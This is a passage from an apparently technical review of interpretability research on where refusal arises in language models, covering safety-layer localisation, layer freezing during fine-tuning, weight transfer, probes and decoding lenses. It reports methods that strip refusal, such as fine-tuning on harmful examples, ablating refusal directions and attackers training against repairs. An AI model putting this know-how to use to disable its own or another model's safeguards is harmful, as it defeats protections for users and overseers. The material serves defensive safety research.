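| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The next table gives the final ranges. Li and colleagues count layers from 0, and the normalised depths here count from 1.

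| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Normalised depth | Scaling factor α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 0.22–0.47 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 0.22–0.41 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 0.39–0.67 | 1.1 |

Phi-3 already refused 270 of the prompts, so the team weakened its layers and looked for the range with the fewest refusals.

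### How firm the boundaries are

Llama-2's lower boundary is sharp, because adding layer 5 to the range lowers the count by 108. The upper boundary is much less certain, because the counts for ranges ending at layers 13 and 14 differ by only ten. Both counts come from the same 721 prompts, so whether chance could explain the difference depends on how many prompts changed in each direction between refusal and non-refusal, which the totals don't show. Chance is an unlikely explanation if ten prompts became refusals and none stopped being refusals, but it could easily explain the difference if 55 became refusals and 45 stopped.

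The team also chose each boundary on the same prompts used to show it, so the peaks are somewhat inflated by selection. They set α in a similar way, moving it away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the counts for different ranges had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. At α = 1.05, four ranges in Llama-2 had counts between 183 and 187, and layers 9–16 had the highest. Choosing α for a large spread makes the ranges look different, but it doesn't show that the same range would have the highest count on other prompts.

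The best evidence for a boundary comes from Phi-3. Weakening the layers with α = 0.8 and strengthening them with α = 1.2 both led to layers 11–15, although both tests used the same prompts. The search may still have stopped too early. With α = 0.8, the count rose from 149 to 177 when layer 10 was added to the range, then fell to 163 when layer 9 was added too, and the team tried no wider range.

The number of harmless prompts a model refuses is also an imperfect measure of safety. When Zhang and colleagues converted Llama-3's activations for such prompts into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens included both "sure" and "unfortunately", which suggests that these prompts are close to the line between answering and refusing. That makes the count sensitive, but a disturbance unrelated to recognising harm could also make the model refuse. Scaling can cause general damage. With layers 7–12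 multiplied by 1.5, Llama-3 answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about making a smile.

Another method can identify different layers in the same model. Layer-specific Editing, a jailbreak defence from 2024, also identifies "safety layers", by removing layers and measuring how much safety declines. Li and colleagues report that the layers it identifies in Llama-2 are entirely different from the ones they found.

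### What base models already distinguish

Li and colleagues credit safety training with creating the safety layers because they found no angle gap in base models. Zhou and colleagues' classifier results cast doubt on part of this conclusion, as does newer evidence from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Linear probes in that paper separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary explains much of the separation but not all of it.

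Safety training therefore added little to what a probe could detect. It may still have changed the middle layers in ways that refusal depends on, but testing this requires experiments on the weights.

Fine-tuning on harmful data also leaves much of this information in place. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to six aligned models, fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples to remove their refusals, and then applied the probes without retraining them. AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995. This is stronger evidence than the success of a newly trained probe would be, because the original direction still worked. However, the scores had shifted, so the original threshold was often useless, with an accuracy of 0.60 or lower in 49 of 72 tests.

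In a small experiment, Li and colleagues copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers into the base model. The hybrid answered questions more logically than the base model but still did not refuse malicious ones, so the later layers' weights were not enough by themselves to produce refusal.

### Freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues propose a defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, that keeps the weights of the safety layers fixed and trains everything else. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary instructions and measured the harmful rate, the share of 520 malicious requests that the model did not refuse. As a control, they froze all the layers before the safety layers, or all the layers after them.

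| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

The harmful rate rose by 3.51 points on average with the safety layers frozen and by 25.53 points with nothing frozen. When the training answers to harmless instructions all opened with a compliant phrase, it rose by 2.84 points with the safety layers frozen and by 58.03 points with nothing frozen.

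The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that freezing any large part of a model preserves its behaviour. In Llama-3, freezing the 19 later layers helped far less than freezing the seven safety layers. Freezing scattered neurons that an earlier method had marked as critical to safety, in the same proportion as the safety layers, gave almost the same harmful rates as freezing nothing.

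These comparisons support the middle of the model as the right region, but they are weaker evidence for exactly where that region starts and ends. Freezing only part of the safety layers protected the models less than freezing all of them, but the comparisons did not include a range of the same width a few layers higher or lower.

Protection weakened as harmful examples entered the training data:

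| Harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

Li and colleagues call the last row 20% malicious data, although 200 of 1,200 examples is 17%. Freezing worked better than not freezing in every row, but with 200 harmful examples both models still answered most malicious requests.

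Freezing middle layers may also limit learning more than these tests suggest. Li and colleagues found little change in MMLU accuracy or in how closely replies matched the wording of reference answers, but neither test measures how well a model learns a demanding new skill. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that training only the middle layers outperformed a standard method by up to 10.2% on school mathematics problems with OLMo2-7B. It places the middle layers between 20% and 80% of depth, a band that contains all four safety ranges. For developers who cannot accept this limit on learning, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes two alternatives: merging weights back after fine-tuning to restore safety, and restricting how the weights may change during training.

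### A replication with purely harmful data

Lee and colleagues repeated the freezing experiment on the same four models, freezing the published ranges of layers but training on 100 harmful examples and no ordinary ones. They also froze the same number of layers elsewhere in each model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model explicitly refused, as a range over three training runs.

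| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Published layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma 2B | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3 mini | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published safety layers gave almost no protection and was not clearly better than freezing other layers in any model. Lee and colleagues point out that the original evaluation used backdoor or ordinary instruction data, but it also included mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples among 1,100, Llama-2 with frozen safety layers answered only 25.6% of malicious requests. The ordinary examples probably diluted the harmful ones, and the learning rate and number of training steps may also have contributed to this result.

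Other experiments by Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. They froze layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest with LoRA, a method that learns small additions to the weights. Refusal stayed close to normal after training on five or ten harmful examples but collapsed after 25. When 5% of 100 training examples were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. At 15%, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing these layers can therefore preserve refusal when a customer's data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but not when an attacker controls the proportion of harmful examples.

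To choose layers 0–17, Lee and colleagues took a model that had stopped refusing after harmful training and patched in the original model's activations, one layer at a time. They found the earliest layer where patching restored refusals to at least half of the maximum, froze every layer up to that point and repeated the training. Six models with layers frozen this way still had refusal rates of only 0% to 4% after training on 100 harmful examples.

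This appears to happen because the remaining layers can learn to override the frozen ones. In a matched comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the activation brought refusals back at layer 15 after ordinary harmful training, and at layer 27 or 28 after training with layers 0–17 frozen. Finding where one damaged model can be repaired therefore does not show which weights to protect in advance. Freezing a middle range also leaves the earliest layers free to change, and training only the first four layers was enough to reduce the refusal rate to 32% or lower in all six models.

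Freezing the layers up to the recovery point reduced the number of replies that the judge model Llama Guard rated unsafe, although it did not preserve refusal. The share of replies that contained no standard refusal but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had almost no such effect, so the position of the frozen layers evidently mattered.

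### Copying weights into an unaligned model

A different test is whether particular weights can add refusal to a model that lacks it. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used two pairs of models, each sharing an architecture. One pair is the 28-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its aligned version, RealSafe-R1-7B. The other is the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and its aligned version, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

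The team copied selected weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one. They tested each hybrid on up to 30 harmful prompts from each benchmark, all of which the aligned model had refused and the unaligned model had answered. They read all the replies themselves. The table shows refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
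|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Feed-forward networks, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Both parts, first half of the model | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Both parts, second half of the model | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. On a new set of 100 harmful prompts, the RealSafe feed-forward hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8. However, the feed-forward networks in Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many weights as attention does, so an advantage for them would be expected even if refusal were spread evenly over all weights. *EnchTable* (2025), a method for transferring safety to fine-tuned models, also reports good results from adjusting only intermediate feed-forward layers.

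Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward networks into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination, adding one block at a time. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but the margins were too small to be strong evidence for the middle of the model. In the RealSafe pair, this block led by a single refusal on two benchmarks and tied with four other blocks on the third. In the Llama pair, it produced two, zero and one refusals on the three benchmarks. The searches broke ties by counting other safe replies, so the six first places depend partly on that rule.

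On the 100 new prompts, used only for the RealSafe pair, layers 8–11 again gave the most refusals of any four-layer block, with 13, but layers 20–23 gave 11. Copying both attention and feed-forward weights for the first, middle or last five layers gave eight refusals each. Copying the second half of the model gave 44, against 24 for the first half. This pair therefore gives only weak evidence that refusal is concentrated around layers 8–11. The Llama pair gives stronger evidence, because almost all the refusal that could be transferred came from the first half. This agrees with the ranges that Li and colleagues found in two other Llama models.

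The blocks also worked very differently together than alone. On TwinPrompt, the Llama pair's eight blocks produced three refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. Zong and colleagues emphasise the opposite effect, in which adding a block reduces refusals. In the RealSafe pair, TwinPrompt refusals fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. On the larger set they fell only from 64 to 61, which could be noise, since the search chose the six blocks on the same prompts and the models sampled their replies at random.

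Copying feed-forward weights also transferred mistaken refusals. In the RealSafe pair, the feed-forward hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused two. This suggests that correct and mistaken refusals depend largely on the same weights in this pair. The team had filtered the prompts for relevance to over-refusal, so 33% is not the rate to expect on ordinary requests.

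Zong and colleagues acknowledge that two model pairs of similar size cannot establish a general pattern. They describe the aligned model in the Llama pair as fine-tuned from the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B. If the other model in the pair is the pre-trained base model, the copied weights contain the effects of ordinary instruction training as well as safety training.

### Whether safety has weights of its own

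Even if refusal depends strongly on certain layers, those layers may serve many other purposes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety cannot be isolated in any linear subspace of the weights.

Their method starts from the difference between the aligned and base weights, Δ_A = W_A − W_0. A matrix decomposition finds the directions along which safety training changed the weights most. If P projects onto those directions, any later fine-tuning update Δ splits into two parts:

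Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the main alignment direction is (1, 0), the part of the update along that direction is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). If alignment directions were specific to safety, the part along them should contain most of the harm in a harmful update but little of the mathematics in a mathematics update.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or mathematics problems and kept only one part of the update. Keeping the part along the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than keeping a part along random directions, but it also preserved more of the mathematical ability. They conclude that the alignment directions are powerful for learning in general. When they trained on a mixture of harmful answers and mathematics, removing these directions reduced both harm and mathematical accuracy.

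In some models, the results are less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. In Llama-2 7B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the main half of the alignment directions preserved 52% of that rise, while keeping a random half preserved 21% to 25%. For mathematics, the main half preserved 60% of the accuracy gain and a random half preserved 50%. The larger advantage for harm only hints that the alignment directions are partly specific to safety, because the two scales may respond differently to an update of the same size. In Llama-3.2 1B, the advantages for harm and mathematics were about equal.

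The team also compared the main directions of different updates on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Harmful training never overlapped most with the reversal of safety training at any layer of any of the five models, although it should have if safety had its own region. In a separate test on ten layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, projecting the update one layer at a time did not separate safety from mathematics either.

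These findings are consistent with the freezing results under light contamination. Freezing can preserve refusal even if the frozen layers also contain weights useful for mathematics, though it may then make mathematics harder to learn. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal at a particular layer of a particular model, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable set of directions encodes only safety.

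Their comparison of activations is weaker evidence. Activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with activations for mathematics problems. But the overlap score, like the angle gap, can miss a small difference that a probe can use, so a high overlap does not contradict the accuracy of the probes that Lee and colleagues trained.

Lee and colleagues also found that they could sometimes remove the harm from a particular update. They briefly fine-tuned only the attention weights of four models, then deleted the two largest directions of each update. Refusal returned to between 76% and 100%. For updates trained on a mixture of harmful and useful data, deleting four directions restored refusal to at least 98%. When they deleted only as many directions as the repair needed, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the task's text but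 only 28% of their improvement in matching reference answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, training for eight epochs instead of three reduced the recovered refusal to 35% of its original level, and an attacker who trained against the repair defeated it completely.

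## Where in the model refusal arises

Experiments on weights suggest that refusal arises in a broad region in the first half or middle of the model. Studies of activations suggest a more detailed sequence in which early-middle to middle layers detect that a request is harmful, a tendency to refuse forms at about the same depth or slightly later, and late layers turn that tendency into words such as "I'm sorry". The evidence for the first stage comes from probes, for the second from interventions, and for the third mainly from decoding, which converts the activations of intermediate layers into token probabilities.

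### Recognising harm

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of base and aligned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked at what each layer's attention and feed-forward network add to the residual stream, the terms a(l) and m(l) in the update equation. In all 36 models, probes on attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better on average than probes on feed-forward outputs, and the gap was largest in early layers. In those layers, adding the attention output also made the residual stream easier to classify, while adding the feed-forward output did not.

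This result partly follows from where the team measured. In the aligned models, they recorded activations just before the reply, at a template token that receives information about the request only through attention. The result therefore shows that the information arrives there early, but feed-forward networks at earlier tokens may have computed it.

Safety training did not systematically improve the probes, which agrees with the earlier findings on base models. It seems to have added the refusal response instead. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal directions before and after the later training stages of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final model's direction. Estimation noise cannot explain this, because directions computed from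 separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly.

### Forming a decision

Researchers infer where the decision to refuse occurs from where interventions stop working, because they cannot observe it directly. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* places the decision at layers 11 and 12, because adding a harmfulness direction after those layers restored refusal far less often.

Reblitz-Richardson tested Llama-3.1-8B on 36 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, swapping activations within each pair to add or remove harmful content. Adding it at layer 16 raised the model's internal refusal signal. Removing it lowered the signal at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is settled before layer 16.

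Redundancy could produce the same asymmetry. If several components already carry the refusal signal by layer 16, removing one source would change little, while adding one to a harmless request could still have an effect. OLMo-3 responded to removal at the layer where its decision was measured. But it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in that test, so this evidence comes more from internal signals than from behaviour.

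Models may also differ in the information they use to decide whether to refuse. In OLMo-3, swapping only the 16 main directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, a similar swap at layer 12 reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. Refusal therefore seems to draw on moral content more broadly in Llama than in OLMo-3. The difference between judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero with 42 pairs.

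Weng and colleagues tested whether the recognition and wording stages are connected. They copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt's run into a harmless prompt's run, and vice versa. They then restored the original feed-forward or attention outputs at a few later layers. If the later feed-forward networks carry the effect, restoring their original outputs should cancel most of it. The table gives results for 50 prompt pairs that the team had not used to choose the layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

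| Model | Layers with copied attention | Layers restored | Effect removed by restoring feed-forward outputs | Effect removed by restoring attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 24–28 | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative number means restoration strengthened the effect. Feed-forward networks clearly mattered more than attention at these layers, though they accounted for less than half of the effect in Llama. The exact choice of layers mattered less. In a related test on the same models, restoring randomly chosen later feed-forward networks removed 30% to 84% of the effect, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected ones.

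Full replies also changed, at least in some models. Copying attention outputs from harmful prompts raised the number of harmless prompts Gemma4-12B refused from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the later feed-forward outputs lowered it to 16. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention outputs left the number of refusals unchanged at 29.

### Turning the decision into words

To measure when refusal turns into words, Weng and colleagues used the logit lens, the simplest form of decoding. They defined the refusal evidence in an activation as

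R = log(P_refusal / P_compliance)

where the two probabilities are totals over lists of typical opening tokens. Suppose that refusal tokens have a total probability of 20% before a feed-forward update and compliance tokens have 40%, so R is −0.69. If the update changes these totals to 60% and 15%, R becomes 1.39, and the update has written 2.08 units of refusal evidence. The team subtracted the average amount written for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

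Feed-forward networks contributed more of this harm-specific evidence than attention did in all 18 aligned models. A median of 64% of their positive contributions came from the last quarter of the layers, compared with 23% in the base models. The logit lens tends to work better on late activations, which could inflate both figures, but this bias alone would not explain the increase from 23% to 64%. However, the team measured the base models without a chat template and at a different token. In a comparison of six pairs of base and aligned models using the same input and token position, safety training still increased the networks' contribution, but at depths that varied between models.

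The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and a vector b that translate its activations into the form the last layer uses. The token probabilities at layer l are then

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(A·h(l) + b))

where norm is the model's final normalisation, W converts the result to logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Researchers choose A and b to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the ones the model finally produces.

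In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options to make the questions open-ended and tracked the probability of "I" across layers. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen they also counted "As", from "As a language model". On questions the models tended to refuse, the probability rose gradually between layers 11 and 25 in Llama and between layers 16 and 35 in Qwen. The peak layers for the refusal direction were the layers where these rises began, 11 and 16. As the team notes, the match in Qwen is only suggestive, because similarities with the direction were close to zero and few questions were refused.

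A rising tuned-lens curve shows that an activation predicts the final token, not that the model has already selected it. The fitted translation may have learned that a harm signal usually leads to "I", even if layer 11 contains nothing specific to that word. This could explain why refusal words appear much later with the logit lens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), "sorry" first became the most probable token at block 22 or 23 of 28 in all 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B. The word was the third token of each reply, so the refusal had already begun, and the paper does not treat these blocks as the place where the decision to refuse occurs.

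The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, which suggests that hazardous content alone does not always trigger the refusal process. The probability of the correct letter jumped at layers 15–18 in Llama and 22–25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer. That near-zero probability partly results from the method, because Epifantsev and colleagues fitted a separate lens to multiple-choice prompts, which the models nearly always answer with a letter. Llama's activations give better evidence. At layer 11, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that Llama mostly refused, about 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 for benign prompts.

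Interventions also suggest that late layers affect how a model words its refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, features tied to content safety had their most specific effect on refusal at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ablating them at layer 31 changed the model's objections from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

### Why recognising harm and refusing can come apart

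Recognition and refusal can also occur at different tokens, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared the end of the instruction with the end of the template. The model has processed the whole request at both positions, but it has processed the markers that introduce the reply only at the later one. Safety training teaches the model how to begin that reply, so refusal could plausibly form at those markers.

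The team computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template, then added each to the model's activations on harmless requests, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94% of requests), and the refusal direction caused the most at layer 11 (100%). In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Because the best layers in Llama-3 are only two apart, token position separates the two directions more clearly than depth does in that model.

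Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so refusal rates alone don't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The normal answer for a harmless request is "No". In Qwen2, steering along the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction evidently changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction made negative replies more likely.

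A partial replication by Reblitz-Richardson supports this only for Qwen2.5-14B, where the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a stricter one that compared it with random vectors of the same length.

This separation helps explain mistaken refusals. When Llama-2 refused harmless requests, it still represented them as harmless at the end of the instruction. Weng and colleagues measured just before the reply and found stronger harm signals in refused harmless prompts than in answered ones, though weaker than in typical harmful requests. These results are compatible, because a refused prompt can be more like a harmful request than other harmless prompts are and still be closer to the harmless group. The results may also differ because they were measured at different token positions.

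The position just before the reply has an unusual structure. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 just before the reply in four models, but above 33 at tokens inside the request in the three models with reported values. With so few effective dimensions, unrelated directions can have high cosines by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a cosine of 0.5 between two directions at this position would not be good evidence of a connection.

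### Weaker refusal in some languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines this gap in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model (layers 0 to 18) for English and Indian languages. The researchers translated 100 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, then computed a harm direction for each language.

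Sarvam-30B encodes harm almost identically across languages in its middle layers. At layer 11, the harm directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The middle layers also held less information about which language the text was in. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing.

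The paper's conclusion that the gap is not a failure to detect harm is slightly too strong, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. The difference between harmful and harmless activations had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so the signal was weaker by a third or more. Probes were also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Adding the harm direction often made the model refuse harmful requests it had previously answered, as expected if the original signal had the right direction but was too weak.

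Differences in later layers may also contribute to weaker refusal in Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, equivalent to six shared experts, but 0.03 at layer 18, about what chance would give. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. Language-specific experts are therefore a plausible cause of the weaker refusal, but the researchers did not test this by exchanging experts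 between languages.

The strongest contributions to refusal words in Sarvam-30B came from layer 18, where the experts promoted refusal and attention suppressed it. Halving that attention output restored refusal in 54% of the harmful cases and raised perplexity by only 9%. Weak refusal can therefore be repaired late in this model as well as in the middle. The refusal direction, meaning the change in activations that accompanied refusal, was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. But the two directions were measured at different token positions, the harm direction in the prompt and the refusal direction where the model gives its verdict, and this may account for much of the difference.

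### Whether refusal has one location

A layer can represent refusal clearly without being necessary for it. A replication of Arditi and colleagues' work in July 2026 examined this distinction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the experimenter ablated each layer's own direction at that layer alone, layer 12 had the largest effect on refusal. Three broader interventions then gave these results on 100 harmful prompts:

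| Intervention | Prompts not refused | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction ablated at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction ablated at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but leaving out layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The direction from layer 12 was the most transferable, because it worked throughout the model and lowered the refusal score most. Yet leaving layer 12 out of the per-layer intervention changed almost nothing, so suppressing refusal does not require intervening at that layer.

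The percentages cannot be used to rank the three interventions, because no real refusals remained under any of them. A keyword search counted the refusals, and the few it found were compliant replies containing words such as "cannot" or "illegal". The experiment also covers only one model.

Leaving out one layer is a weak test of redundancy. Neighbouring layers usually have similar refusal directions, so ablation at layer 13 probably removes most of what layer 12 added. The result shows that the other 31 interventions are enough, but not that each layer independently supports refusal. Self-repair also makes single-layer tests hard to interpret.

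Attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, provide more direct evidence that the mechanism is spread out. In OLMo-3, the most important head accounted for 11.7% of the refusal-specific contribution from attention, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward networks supplied 38% of what the model wrote at the position just before the reply. Weng and colleagues' results might suggest a larger share, but they measured the conversion into refusal words, which happens mostly in later layers.

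Some individual layers can still matter a great deal. Layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni did in Foo and Lee's ablations, but they measured only the first token, and the effect on full replies could be smaller.

### Depth across models

The next table compares normalised depths, calculated by dividing the layer number by the total number of layers. For studies that count layers from 0, the calculation first adds one to the layer number. If a study doesn't state where its count starts, its entry could be off by up to 0.04.

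| Model (layers) | What the study measured | Normalised depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (32) | Harmfulness direction induces most refusals | 0.28 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Sarvam-30B (19) | Harm directions agree across languages | 0.63 | *Decided Upstream, Written Late* |
| Sarvam-30B (19) | Adding the harm direction works well | 0.32–0.58 | *Decided Upstream, Written Late* |
| Llama-3 8B (32) | Refusal direction induces most refusals | 0.34 | Zhao and colleagues |
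| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Peak layer for the refusal direction | 0.34 | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Single-layer ablation has the largest effect | 0.38 | July 2026 replication |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Removing harmful content lowers the refusal signal | 0.25–0.44 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama-3 70B (80) | Selected refusal direction | 0.31 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | Peak layer for the refusal direction | 0.44 | Epifantsev and colleagues |
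| Gemma-2-9B (42) | Content-safety features have their most specific effect | 0.48 | *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Largest ablation effect among four layers | 0.57 | Foo and Lee |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Refusal token rises, tuned lens | 0.34–0.78 | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | Refusal token rises, tuned lens | 0.44–0.97 | Epifantsev and colleagues |
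| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | "Sorry" becomes the top token, logit lens | 0.79–0.82 | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |
| 18 aligned models | Median of 64% of positive feed-forward refusal writing | 0.75–1.00 | Weng and colleagues |
| Sarvam-30B (19) | Largest contribution to refusal words | 1.00 | *Decided Upstream, Written Late* |

Results are most consistent for the Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Four groups using different methods found the decision-related layers at a depth of 0.44 or less, and refusal words developed in later layers. Tests in other model families suggest somewhat greater depths, from 0.44 to 0.57, but there are too few to separate the effect of the family from that of the method.

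Model size poorly predicts the depth at which refusal arises, as the layers chosen by Arditi and colleagues' rule showed. The stages also overlap. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction strongly affected refusal at layers shallower than the one where the researchers measured its agreement across languages.

Hoffend (2025) found a much later signal in Llama-3.1-70B, but it is weak evidence about where recognition begins. The study compared harmful prompts with benign ones and subtracted the difference that a harmless paraphrase produced. For ordinary harmful requests, the remaining difference peaked at layers 75–77 of 80. Harmful and benign prompts lead to different replies, and late activations reflect the words the model is about to write, so the peak may reflect the coming reply rather than recognition. Hoffend changed no activations and acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish a cause.

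### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Mixture-of-experts models seem to follow a similar order, but only a few have been studied. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, as in Sarvam-30B, experts in the last layer pushed most strongly towards refusal, while an attention component pushed against it. That component was in layer 40 of 48 in Qwen and in the last layer in Sarvam. Amplifying the late experts in Qwen raised its refusal rate by at most 24 percentage points before the output broke down, so an intervention that works in one model may not work in another, even if refusal arises in similar layers.

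Reasoning models complicate the search for where refusal arises because they write a chain of thought before they answer. In *First Token Matters* (2026), the last three layers of one such model favoured "Okay" as the first token, with probabilities between 0.31 and 0.64. These layers ranked refusal words lower whether or not the model eventually refused. A layer search that scores only the first generated token could therefore miss refusal completely in such a model.

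Weng and colleagues followed six Qwen reasoning models through their chains of thought. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout, but feed-forward networks added little refusal evidence until just before the visible answer. The median total then jumped to 16.8, compared with 13.9 with reasoning off. The jump shows when refusal wording appears, but the refusal may have been determined earlier in the chain of thought.

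Interventions just before the answer support this possibility. Copying attention outputs from harmful prompts raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 11 to 39 out of 100 when the model answered without reasoning, but only from 7 to 9 when it reasoned first. A completed chain of thought probably limits how much a change at the answer's first token affects the rest of the reply.

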